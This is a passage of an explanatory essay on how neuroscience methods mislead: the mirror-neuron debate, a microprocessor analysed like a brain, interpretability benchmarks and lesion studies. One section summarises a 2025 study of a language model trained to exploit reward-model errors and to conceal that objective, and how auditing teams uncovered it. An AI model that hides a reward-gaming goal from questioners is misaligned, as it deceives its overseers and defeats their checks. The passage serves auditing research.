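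On this account, different experience should produce different matches. Catmur and colleagues tested this in 2007 with the magnetic-pulse method. Before training, people who watched a video of a moving index finger showed stronger twitches in their own index finger, and the same was true for the little finger. The researchers then trained them to move the little finger when they saw the index finger move, and the reverse. After training, watching an index finger move produced stronger twitches in the little finger, and watching a little finger move produced stronger twitches in the index finger.

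The experiment shows that training can reverse a mirror response, although it measured muscles and not single neurons. It does not show that the original response was also learned. The monkey cells that respond to the sound of tearing paper are better evidence for that, since macaques can hardly have evolved a response to paper. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a continuing debate about whether inherited tendencies guide the learning.

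Hickok saw the learned origin of mirror neurons as a reason to doubt that they represent meaning. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, people start to blink at the tone, but the blink does not represent the tone's meaning. Press, Heyes and Kilner (2011), in *Learning to understand others' actions*, objected that mirror neurons might develop through associative learning and still contribute to understanding. Nautilus' *Mirror Neurons Are Essential, but Not in the Way You Think* reports that Heyes has compared them to the brain's systems for reading. Nobody is born with a reading system, but a literate adult cannot read without one. The learned origin is Heyes's own theory, and she does not treat it as an argument against a useful function.

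Catmur's result bears on function because participants whose little finger twitched at the sight of a moving index finger presumably still knew which finger they had seen. Their recognition of the movement therefore did not depend on the twitch response, wherever that response came from. The response might still be useful for something else, such as preparing a reply, as when a person sees a ball thrown and gets ready to catch it.

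In *Corticospinal Neurons in Macaque Ventral Premotor Cortex with Mirror Properties* (2009), Kraskov, Dancause and colleagues studied 64 cells in F5 that send signals down to the spinal cord. About half changed their activity when the monkey watched an experimenter grip an object, including 17 that stopped firing altogether, although they fired actively when the monkey itself grasped food. Kraskov and colleagues suggested a further possible function, that this silence might help the monkey keep still while it watches.

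### Telling grips apart and reading intentions

*What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (Heyes and Catmur, 2021) reviews research from the decade after a journal published a debate on these questions. It draws on studies of patients, brain stimulation, and pattern analysis, which decodes the action a person is watching from fine patterns of brain activity.

They concluded that the brain areas thought to contain mirror neurons contribute to low-level processing of observed actions, such as telling one grip from another, but not to high-level interpretation, such as inferring what someone intends. According to a passage from the review quoted in *Motor Mindreading?*, these areas represent, for instance, the movements involved in opening a particular bottle, but not the general goal of opening something. A person needs to represent that goal to recognise that unscrewing a bottle and pulling the lid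 off a box are the same kind of action.

They also found strong evidence that the areas play a causal role in copying the form of body movements, and compelling evidence that the motor system helps people distinguish speech sounds in noise. It remained unclear whether mirror neurons in particular play a causal role in speech perception. Studies testing the broken-mirror theory of autism had failed to support it. These results fit the weak contribution to speech that Hickok had allowed for, but not the general theory he had argued against.

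The conclusions are about whole brain areas, and only 17 per cent of the F5 cells in the 1996 study were mirror neurons. A magnetic pulse or a stroke also affects the other cells in the area. If disrupting premotor cortex makes people worse at telling grips apart, the cause may be disruption of the mirror neurons, the cells around them, or both. To isolate the contribution of mirror neurons, an experiment would have to change their activity without affecting the other cells.

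### What defenders can still claim

Rizzolatti and the philosopher Corrado Sinigaglia have defended a general principle, the mirror mechanism, by which the brain turns a sensory representation of another's behaviour into the observer's own motor representation. Their strongest argument is that Rizzolatti's group always allowed for other ways of recognising actions, so a patient who recognises hammering without being able to hammer does not refute the theory. Defenders hold that a purely visual analysis might tell an observer what a movement looks like, but not what the action is about or how it relates to other actions. On this view, the motor system adds a kind of understanding that comes from knowing how to act.

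Motor knowledge may still contribute something to understanding. Hickok himself discussed a proposal by Mahon and Caramazza that motor knowledge enriches concepts but does not create them. Anyone can recognise saxophone playing, but a person who has held the instrument may notice that the player is a beginner. The results from patients and the group correlations are compatible with such a contribution.

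However, if "understanding" means the kind that depends on one's own motor system, then the claim that it requires that system is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Defenders need to name something that only observers with an intact motor system can do, such as predicting the next movement or noticing clumsiness. Experimenters can test claims of that kind, but they are much narrower than the claim that we understand actions because their motor representations are active.

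A newer version of the defence holds that a movement itself carries information about the intention behind it. People reach for a bottle slightly differently when they mean to drink from it than when they mean to move it, and the Open Encyclopedia describes research suggesting that observers may use such differences to infer what comes next. Mirror neurons that respond to the details of a movement could then help observers infer intentions without representing those intentions themselves. This is compatible with Heyes and Catmur's conclusion about low-level processing, provided that the interpretation happens elsewhere in the brain.

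*Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions*, a 2023 study of recordings from monkeys, concluded that F5 mirror neurons mostly represent actions differently when the monkey watches them than when it performs them. That is a problem for the original argument that the monkey understands what it sees because the two representations are similar.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*, describes a more favourable result from a 2026 study by Chatzimichail and colleagues in *Science Advances*. The researchers recorded from 433 premotor neurons in two macaques while the animals grasped four objects, each requiring a different grip, and while they watched a person do the same. They classed 285 of the cells as mirror neurons. That is a far higher share than in the 1996 study, but the two studies used different tasks and tests, so the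 shares are hard to compare.

Individual cells rarely showed the same activity when the monkey acted as when it watched a person act. The patterns across the whole population partly overlapped, most clearly in the middle of the movement and at the end of the grasp. The researchers could use this activity to predict the speed and position of the hand and fingers, both for the monkey's own movements and for the person's. A model trained on activity during watching also predicted the monkey's own movements, but a model trained on activity during acting predicted the person's movements less well.

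The headline overstates the study's findings. Cells that fired only when the monkey acted also tracked the details of its movements, so this is not unique to mirror neurons. The monkeys always used the same grip for the same object, so a decoder might have been partly detecting the object's shape. Vassilis Raos, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the study identifies information in the cells' activity but "does not establish their full functional or causal role in understanding others". His group now plans to vary the object and the action independently.

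## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

Researchers have argued about mirror neurons for three decades partly because they have no independent way to find out what the cells do. When two methods give different answers about a part of the brain, nobody can look up the right one. But researchers can try the methods on a system they already understand and see whether the methods lead to the known answer.

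Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a computer chip as if it were a brain. They recorded its activity, damaged it one part at a time and analysed the results. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem that led them to the chip. Neuroscientists need the right data to test a new method of analysis, but they need a method they trust to tell whether data are worth collecting.

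### A radio and a computer

The study was modeled on Yuri Lazebnik's essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells die, had noticed that his field seemed to understand less as it published more. More than 23,000 papers had appeared on a single protein, p53, and its function only looked more mysterious. His old mathematics teacher had advised testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik had a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components, so he imagined how biologists would try to repair it if they knew only that it was a box that ought to play music.

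The biologists would buy many identical working radios, open them, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. Eventually someone takes out a wire and the music stops. The wire connects the radio to a long metal rod that slides out of the case, so the biologists name the rod the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds that some radios play well without the rod but need a graphite object, which becomes the Really Important Component. The two groups argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

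The rod and the graphite object are presumably aerials for different wavebands. All the experiments in the story are sound. The biologists go wrong only because they ask how important a part is without asking what it is important for.

In the end the biologists have a catalogue of parts, connections and the effects of removing each part. If a component has burned out, the catalogue is enough, because they can replace it with an intact one. It is not enough if an adjustable component is set wrongly, because the setting changes neither the component's appearance nor its connections. An engineer could fix both faults. Lazebnik thought this was because of the engineer's language. A circuit diagram gives the value of every component, so anyone with the training can calculate what the circuit will do.

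Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story. One researcher measures voltages across a computer's motherboard, and another photographs the heat each part gives off. A third pushes an electrode into the part of the processor that does arithmetic, finds a spot that responds to certain numbers, and concludes that it is a number area. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with a faulty display share damage to the video card. Brown grants that such findings can be useful, and his researchers learn to diagnose a broken disk controller. But none of them can explain how the computer works, and he thinks neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms more than further measurements.

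Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a real microprocessor design, so they could not choose their results as the writer of a thought experiment can.

### The chip and its three behaviours

The microprocessor was the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several chips in sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. They used this wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run commercial video games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment, a more complete record than anyone has obtained from a brain.

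Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing. They also tried *Asteroids*, but chose the three games that reliably produced pictures.

Engineers describe such a chip at several levels. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and fetches the next. An instruction might tell it to add two numbers held in registers, which each store one byte. The arithmetic logic unit does the addition using adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead a researcher towards this description. They could also check individual findings, because they knew how each part worked.

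### Wiring and lesions

Some neuroscientists hope to understand the brain by mapping all its connections, and such a map already existed for the chip. Jonas and Kording applied a program they had designed to identify types of neuron from their connections to the area around three of the chip's registers. The program sorted the transistors into several types. One type stored information from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and another controlled the flow of data into and out of the registers. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a one into a zero or a zero into a one.

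The analysis was a partial success, because these groups correspond to real differences in what the transistors do. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the program had detected differences in how the transistors are connected. A neuroscientist might easily have mistaken these for different kinds of cell. The groups also do little to explain how the processor carries out an instruction. Jonas and Kording still thought the map extremely useful, since nobody could have simulated the chip without it.

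Next they damaged the transistors one at a time by forcing each one's input high, which left it permanently switched on. With each transistor damaged, they started each game and checked whether the game drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

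Each of the 186 transistors in the second row is necessary for one game and unnecessary for the other two. A neuropsychologist who found a brain area with that profile might well conclude that it was dedicated to one behaviour. Jonas and Kording raise the possibility of a "Donkey Kong transistor", then explain that the idea is absurd because a transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two binary digits, for any program that needs it.

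A transistor can still matter to only one of the three games. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on prevents the adder from carrying a one from the fifth binary digit to the sixth. A game that never needs this carry before its first picture will start normally, and a game that needs it even once may crash. If only *Donkey Kong* happens to need it, the experiment will classify the transistor as necessary for *Donkey Kong* alone. (The example is invented, but the processor's adder works in this way.)

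The number of transistors that seem specialized for one game depends on how many games the researchers test. By the published counts, a game needs an average of about 1,755 transistors to start, which is (186 + 2 × 200 + 3 × 1,560) divided by 3. A researcher who tested only one game would find about that many necessary and would have no reason to think that any of them did anything else. Testing a second game would leave an average of about 129 transistors that the first game needs and the second does not. Testing all three leaves an average of 62 per game that neither of the other two needs. A fourth game could lower that number but never raise it. The anterior cingulate's apparent selectivity for pain also depended on the choice of comparisons.

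Testing more games would reduce the error but would not reveal what any transistor does, because every game uses nearly all of the processor's basic operations. Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step, or if they had controlled exactly which code it was running. For example, researchers could run one short program that only adds numbers and another that only copies them. The transistors that stop the first program but not the second would be good candidates for parts of the adder, and many of them should lie close together on the chip. If the researchers also recorded which sums came out wrong, they could probably work out which binary digit a transistor served.

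Their test also recorded only whether the first picture appeared, so lesions to some of the 1,565 transistors "without effect" might have spoiled the game a minute later. The lesions held transistors on, which is not the same as removing them, and forcing them off instead could have given a different list.

Ablating a feature in a language model raises the same problem of comparison. If removing a feature reduces lying but not translation or arithmetic, the feature may look specific to deception only because nobody tested whether the model could still write fiction.

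### Tuning, rhythms and hidden signals

Jonas and Kording then analysed the chip's activity, counting each time a transistor switched on as a spike, the electrical impulse of a neuron. The resulting patterns looked surprisingly like recordings from real neurons.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's recent switching rate during *Space Invaders* against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some had a single preferred brightness and others had more complicated curves, as neurons in the visual system do. None of the five tuned transistors they show is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suggest that the tuning probably arises because screen brightness and the processor's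 activity both vary with the stage of the game.

A feature label in a language model summarises much the same evidence as a tuning curve. The tuned transistors show that such a summary can be accurate and still suggest the wrong function. The experiment exaggerates this problem because the game shows only a few colours, and so only a few levels of brightness. A neuroscientist who controlled the screen would vary brightness independently of everything else.

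To imitate fMRI and other methods that measure many neurons at once, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching in several areas of the chip. Each area had its own oscillations. The strength of the signal across frequencies roughly followed a mathematical pattern that researchers often find in brains and sometimes interpret as a sign that the brain organises itself into a critical state. On the chip, the locations and frequencies of the oscillations were by-products of the computation and revealed little about the flow of information. Jonas and Kording say they had expected the chip's signal to have much sharper peaks.

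The transistors also resembled neurons in how they switched together. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet large groups switched at the same moment far more often than independent transistors would. Networks of neurons show the same pattern, and researchers often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But transistors interact in a very simple way and still produced the pattern, so it does not distinguish simple interactions from complicated ones.

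Jonas and Kording looked for which parts of the chip influence which by using Granger causality, a method that economists and neuroscientists apply to signals that change over time. To test whether area X influences area Y, a researcher predicts Y's activity first from Y's own past, and then from the past of both X and Y. If the second prediction is better, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. But X can help to predict Y without having any effect on it, for example because a third area drives both and reaches X first.

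The method correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. It also correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong*, it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers. Without the chip's design, a researcher could not have told which results to believe. Answering questions from the public in *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), Kording said that statisticians know such methods do not measure causes, but that every experimentalist he had discussed them with wanted to interpret the results as causal.

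The most encouraging result came from dimensionality reduction, which describes the activity of many units as a mixture of a few underlying patterns. Jonas and Kording applied one version of it to all 3,510 transistors during *Space Invaders*, extracted six patterns, and compared each with 25 signals that they knew the chip used. Three of the patterns followed signals that the chip depends on: the clock, which is the regular pulse that keeps the parts of the processor in step; the clock's opposite phase; and the signal that switches the processor between reading from memory and writing to it.

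A processor can't work without a clock, but knowing that it has one doesn't explain how it adds or decodes an instruction. Neuroscientists who find that a pattern of brain activity matches some variable often conclude that the variable is important to the brain. The clock is more important to the chip than many of the signals that the previous experiments picked up, yet finding it doesn't show what the chip computes.

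The researchers could also name the patterns only because they already had the list of 25 signals. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, and they showed the clearest matches. Nobody has a comparable list for a brain or for the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT before publishing it. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some audience members said they had thought of the same experiment years before, while others accused him of taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man.

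The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain can respond differently to the same situation, whereas a computer should give the same response every time. When one brain circuit fails, another can often compensate. Evolution produced the brain over millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications. Learning changes the connections between neurons, so in the brain "the software is the hardware", but a processor's wiring stays the same whatever program it runs.

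Jonas and Kording accept that we should be cautious about generalising from chips to brains, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It has no random variation and only a few thousand parts, all of which researchers can observe and change. Lazebnik had already made a similar argument to people who told him that cells were too complex for an engineer's approach, replying that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complex one.

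That reply is convincing about size and randomness, but less so about learning. *Donkey Kong* exists only in a program outside the processor, so no study of the transistors could have found a part devoted to it. In a brain, learning changes the connections themselves, and a part may come to serve mainly one behaviour. Training also sets the strengths of a language model's connections, so a feature that contributes only to deception is possible. Researchers who find a candidate would still have to test it against many more than three behaviours.

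Animal experiments can also test much more specific behaviours than whole video games. One participant in the public question session pointed out that experimenters can compare narrow abilities in monkeys, for instance by showing that a lesion impairs reaching but not grasping. Jonas answered that a processor can in principle run any program. But he granted that the 6502 was a small system with few behaviours, closer to a roundworm than to a mouse, and said that the greater obstacle in complex animals was their ability to recover from damage. Lesions that separate reaching from grasping still reveal more about function than the results for the 186 transistors do. The later section on lesions discusses how far such comparisons go.

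A related complaint is that the simulation covered only the beginning of each game, because the simulator was too slow for long sessions and had no joystick. Jonas and Kording agree that many kinds of computation never occurred in their recordings, so dimensionality reduction could not have found them. Longer recordings would probably have improved that analysis and might have changed some of the lesion results. They would not necessarily have removed the false tuning to brightness, because brightness and the processor's activity would presumably still have changed together as the game moved between stages.

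Some critics blamed the experimenters. One told Jonas that the paper had shown only that he was a bad experimentalist. Jonas reported that many neuroscientists agreed with his criticism of every method except the one they used themselves. The paper describes its own use of the methods as naive and says a better study would have required experiments that isolate a single computation, analyses that look for structure at several levels, and a theory. For example, if researchers had suspected that the processor contained adders, they could have looked for them.

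The study has a serious limitation: Jonas and Kording did not test how much a skilled experimenter with a good hypothesis could learn about the chip, and they judged for themselves whether the results amounted to understanding. They could have given the recordings to neuroscientists who did not know what the system was and scored their conclusions. The study still shows that the usual analyses can produce tuned units, regional rhythms and apparent specialists in a system where the obvious interpretation of each is false. Finding the same things in a brain is therefore not enough to establish those interpretations. Jonas concluded that researchers should not collect large datasets without testable theories to guide them.

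Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests learning more from the chip by controlling the voltages on a single transistor and observing its output, which would show that it is a switch. Applying the same procedure to small groups of transistors would reveal the logic gates, then the adders and other modules. With a map of the wiring, this could lead to a description that would satisfy an engineer.

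Benster's example from biology is a 2018 experiment on young zebrafish by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues. The fish swim to keep their place in a current, which the researchers imitated by moving a striped pattern beneath them. They recorded from nearly all the neurons in the brain, identified groups that were active during swimming, and destroyed some of them with a laser. Some fish swam less vigorously, as expected. But fish that lost one area researchers had thought important for swimming began to swim more often. The team also stimulated small groups of neurons to see which others responded, which is closer to the procedure Benster recommends for the chip.

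Benster notes that the procedure is difficult to apply to brains because nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules at all. The procedure is easy to begin in a language model, where researchers can set the activity of any unit, but they also have to decide which groups of units to treat as one part.

### Artificial networks as test subjects

Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to much larger chips. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes testing the methods on artificial neural networks instead of a processor. These networks resemble brains more closely than a processor does, because they consist of many units that each combine weighted inputs from others and because they learn their abilities. Some networks trained to recognise objects also predict the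 activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys.

When an analysis of brain data fails, researchers can blame a region they did not record from or a change in the animal's state. Neither explanation applies to an artificial network, so a failure there is more likely to come from the method.

Lindsay describes how artificial networks have cast doubt on an assumption neuroscientists held for decades, that a neuron which responds strongly and selectively to a stimulus is important for processing it. Several studies compared the selectivity of single units in artificial networks with how well the network performed its task. They found that selectivity mattered much less than the neuroscience literature would suggest, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. This matters for reverse inference because even a highly selective unit may contribute little to the behaviour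 it seems to explain.

Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, and Lindsay considers this an advantage for testing methods. If researchers already know the answer, that knowledge may lead them to it, and they may credit the method instead. (Jonas and Kording's list of 25 known signals gave this kind of help.) Researchers who test methods only on simple systems they designed themselves may also favour methods that find only simple mechanisms. Lindsay therefore recommends using a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then testing a prediction of that hypothesis with a new experiment. A method is useful if it regularly leads to hypotheses that survive such tests.

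This check doesn't require a known answer, but it is less decisive than a comparison with one. A hypothesis may predict one intervention correctly and be wrong about others, and researchers can't count the mechanisms that a method missed. Developers of interpretability methods have therefore also built networks whose mechanisms they know.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues described the tool Tracr in 2023. It translates a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each symbol occurs, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, researchers know which part of the network carries out each step, and they can check whether a method finds it. Such a network is much tidier than a trained one, so Lindner and colleagues also studied compressed versions, in which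 several variables have to share the same units, as they appear to do in real language models.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic in *InterpBench* (2024) by training networks to contain a known circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. The training rewarded each part of the circuit for doing its assigned job and penalised the rest of the network for influencing the answer. The weights therefore come from training, as in an ordinary model, but the researchers know which parts matter. They used these networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically.

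Jonas and Kording could only judge whether their results added up to a satisfying explanation. With a benchmark that has planted circuits, researchers can measure how often a method selects parts inside the circuit and how often it selects parts outside it. The ratio of these two rates is a Bayes factor for the method's selections, like the one Poldrack calculated for Broca's area. Suppose, for illustration, that a method selects 80 per cent of the parts inside the circuit and 5 per cent of those outside. Selection then multiplies the odds that a part belongs to the circuit by 16. If only one part in a hundred belongs, the probability that a selected part does is still only about 14 per cent. The rates may also be worse in a large language model, where nobody planted the circuits and the model may not divide into neat circuits at all.

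### A model trained to have a hidden objective

These benchmarks test whether a method can find a mechanism. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether people could find a goal that a language model had been trained to have. They reported the results in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training and sometimes give a bad answer a high score. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to avoid revealing its objective when asked.

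To check that the model had acquired a general objective and not just a collection of habits, the researchers tested it on errors it had read about but had never been trained to exploit, and it exploited those too. This is much better evidence of goal pursuit than an active feature would be, because the model acted as its objective implied in situations where training had not rewarded it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Their task was to find any worrying behaviour and explain its cause. This design avoids the problem Lindsay described, because the organisers knew the answer.

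Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, with no access to its internal activity or training data. In a second study, researchers who already knew the objective compared eight techniques for finding it.

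The result is encouraging for auditors who have full access to a model, but it does not measure the value of examining activity alone, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included the invented documents. An objective that emerged by accident in ordinary training would probably leave no such explicit description. Four teams and one model are also too few to estimate how often an audit succeeds. To learn how often auditors raise false alarms, researchers would also have to give teams models without a hidden objective, as a control like the dead salmon.

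## Lesions: what the loss of a part shows about its function

Researchers who plant a circuit or an objective in a network can check whether their methods find it. Brains and ordinarily trained language models offer no such check, so the strongest test is usually to remove a part and see what goes wrong. In *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018) call lesions "the highest court of appeal" when theories of brain function conflict, and think lesion studies should therefore meet the strictest standards.

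A region's activity during a task can be a by-product, in which case people could still do the task without the region. If they can no longer do it after a lesion there, the activity was probably more than a by-product, but the lesion doesn't show what the region contributed.

The psychologist Richard Gregory made this point around 1960 with a radio. Removing a resistor may make the radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function was to suppress howling. The resistor may have limited how strongly an amplifier boosts its signal, and without it the amplifier boosts its own output over and over. The howl is what the remaining components do without the resistor. Similarly, a person who starts swearing after a frontal injury has not necessarily lost a centre for politeness.

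A deficit after a lesion therefore supports only the conclusion that, in this system and on this task, the behaviour depended on the missing part or on something else the lesion disturbed. Much of the research on lesions since then has examined what else they disturb.

### Silencing one area can upset another

In 2015 Timothy Otchy, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues reported that briefly silencing a brain area can do more harm than destroying it. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, they discovered this by accident. They had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the part of the motor cortex involved in moving the paws, the rats could no longer do it, so the motor cortex seemed necessary for the task.

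Then an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex, and Ölveczky decided to destroy that part permanently with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not practised since. The researchers found the same difference between temporary and permanent loss in more rats. They reasoned that no other circuit could have learned the task without practice, so the motor cortex had never controlled it, and the drug must have disrupted other circuits that did.

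In zebra finches, a region called Nif sends signals to neurons that are crucial for singing. The birds' songs lost their structure when researchers silenced Nif temporarily, yet birds can sing after losing it permanently. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, explain that suddenly silencing Nif disrupted activity in an area that receives its signals. Once that area had adjusted to the missing input, the song returned.

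Quintana and colleagues use two terms for this difference. An instructive area supplies information that the brain uses to perform the task, while a permissive area supplies only the background input that keeps other areas working normally. A radio's power supply is permissive in this sense, since the radio is silent without it but the tune doesn't depend on it.

Recovery after a permanent lesion doesn't prove that an area was merely permissive, because another area may have taken over. Mice that lost the part of the cortex that processes whisker touch could do a whisker task again within about two days, but only with experience, which suggests relearning. In another study, mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing the auditory cortex, but not when researchers silenced it with light for the same length of time. The injury itself may have set off changes that helped the mice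 recover.

Quintana and colleagues therefore designed a three-stage test and applied it to the primary visual cortex of 13 mice that had learned to detect faint patterns.

1. They silenced the area with light on a third of the trials. Detection became much worse on those trials.
2. They silenced it throughout each daily session for six days. From the first full day, the mice detected patterns about as well as they had without any silencing.
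3. They went back to silencing it on a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first full day.

If the visual cortex had only supplied background input, the areas that depended on it should have adjusted during the second stage, and brief silencing should no longer have mattered in the third. If the adjustment had worn off overnight, when the visual cortex was active again, the mice should have done badly at the start of each session in the second stage, and they did not. Quintana and colleagues concluded that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for this task and can switch to other areas when it is unavailable.

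The researchers' recordings showed that continuous light reduced firing by about three quarters, so some of the recovery may have depended on the remaining activity. But mice also recovered substantially after the researchers destroyed their visual cortex. These mice lost many neurons in the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to the cortex, so permanent lesions have distant effects too.

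### Two parts that can do the same job

If two parts can each do a job alone, removing either may have little effect. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, tested this in mice that had to plan a movement and wait before making it. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicts the upcoming movement.

Li and colleagues briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, and afterwards the activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover. After they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, each side could maintain the activity alone. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, and when the connection is intact, one can correct the other.

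A researcher who had silenced only one side, whether left or right, might have wrongly concluded that it was unimportant. But the other side does not always compensate. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* describes an earlier experiment in which inhibiting one side during the wait biased the animals' choices towards that side. The intact hemisphere may need time to restore the plan before the movement starts.

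Cutting the corpus callosum can have effects beyond the loss of the connection. In *Reduction of corpus callosum activity during whisking leads to interhemispheric decorrelation*, another group reports that the cut suppressed activity across the cortex for more than half an hour. They used a genetic method to block the connection instead.

The control of eye movements is a similar case. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes the eyes jump. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques in animals, reports that permanently removing one of these areas impairs the movements only briefly, while removing both has lasting effects.

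Redundancy also makes it harder to divide credit between parts. One approach, explained in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, uses the Shapley value from game theory and treats brain regions as players who share the credit for a result. Suppose that either hemisphere alone is enough for a mouse to keep its plan. Adding the left hemisphere to a brain with neither raises performance from 0 to 1, but adding it to a brain that already has the right one changes nothing. The left hemisphere's Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, ½, and the right hemisphere's is the same. Removing one hemisphere at a time from an intact brain would have given both a value of zero.

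Lesioning parts in combination is difficult because there are so many combinations. The 6502 processor has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and a language model has far more pairs of units. Researchers therefore need some idea of which parts might compensate for each other's loss before they start.

A short disturbance can also show whether one area directs another. If one area sets the state of both, disturbing it should have a lasting effect, whereas if the two hold the same information independently, the undisturbed one should restore the other. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* reports that briefly silencing the superior colliculus on one side in mice left the premotor cortex biased afterwards. For this kind of choice, the colliculus therefore does more than hold a copy of the information in the cortex.

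Even when behaviour recovers completely, the circuit may not work as it did before. In one experiment, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in a region that controls song in songbirds. The songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, but *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that some of the region's activity remained abnormal.

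### Strokes follow the blood vessels

Researchers can choose which part of a mouse's brain to silence, but most lesions in people come from strokes, and a blocked artery damages whatever tissue it supplies. This matters in a long dispute over apraxia of speech, a difficulty in planning speech movements that is not caused by muscle weakness.

In 1996 Nina Dronkers compared the brain scans of 25 stroke patients with the disorder and 19 without it. All 25 had damage to the same small part of the left insula, and none of the 19 did. The result was influential, and *Uncovering the functional anatomy of the human insula during speech* describes later lesion and fMRI studies that also linked the area to speech.

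Dronkers had grouped her patients by symptom, but in 2004 Argye Hillis and colleagues grouped theirs by lesion, comparing 40 patients who had insular damage with 40 who did not. They found an association between apraxia of speech and Broca's area, but none with the insula.

One explanation is that the insula lies in the territory of the middle cerebral artery, where strokes are common. A large stroke there often damages the insula along with nearby areas. If lasting speech problems mostly follow large strokes, the patients who have them will usually have insular damage, whichever area's damage causes the problems.

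The two studies also tested patients at different times after the stroke. Hillis and colleagues examined theirs within 24 hours, but *A case of pure apraxia of speech after left hemisphere stroke* argues that doctors cannot tell temporary apraxia from the lasting kind at that stage, partly because the brain is swollen. Early testing leaves little time for other areas to compensate, but it also picks up disturbances in areas far from the damage, as drug injections do in rats. Later testing is less affected by these disturbances, but other areas have had more time to compensate.

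An invented example shows how the layout of the arteries can mislead researchers. Suppose area A is needed for clear speech, and damage to either its front or its back half causes apraxia of speech. Area B has nothing to do with speech but lies nearer the trunk of the artery that supplies both areas. Of 40 patients, 10 have damage to B and the front of A, 10 have damage to B and the back of A, and 20 have damage elsewhere.

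| | Patients with apraxia (20) | Patients without apraxia (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to B | 20 | 0 |
| Damage to the front of A | 10 | 0 |
| Damage to the back of A | 10 | 0 |

The usual analysis tests each voxel separately, so it finds a perfect association for B and a weaker one for each half of A. A larger study would produce the same result with more confidence.

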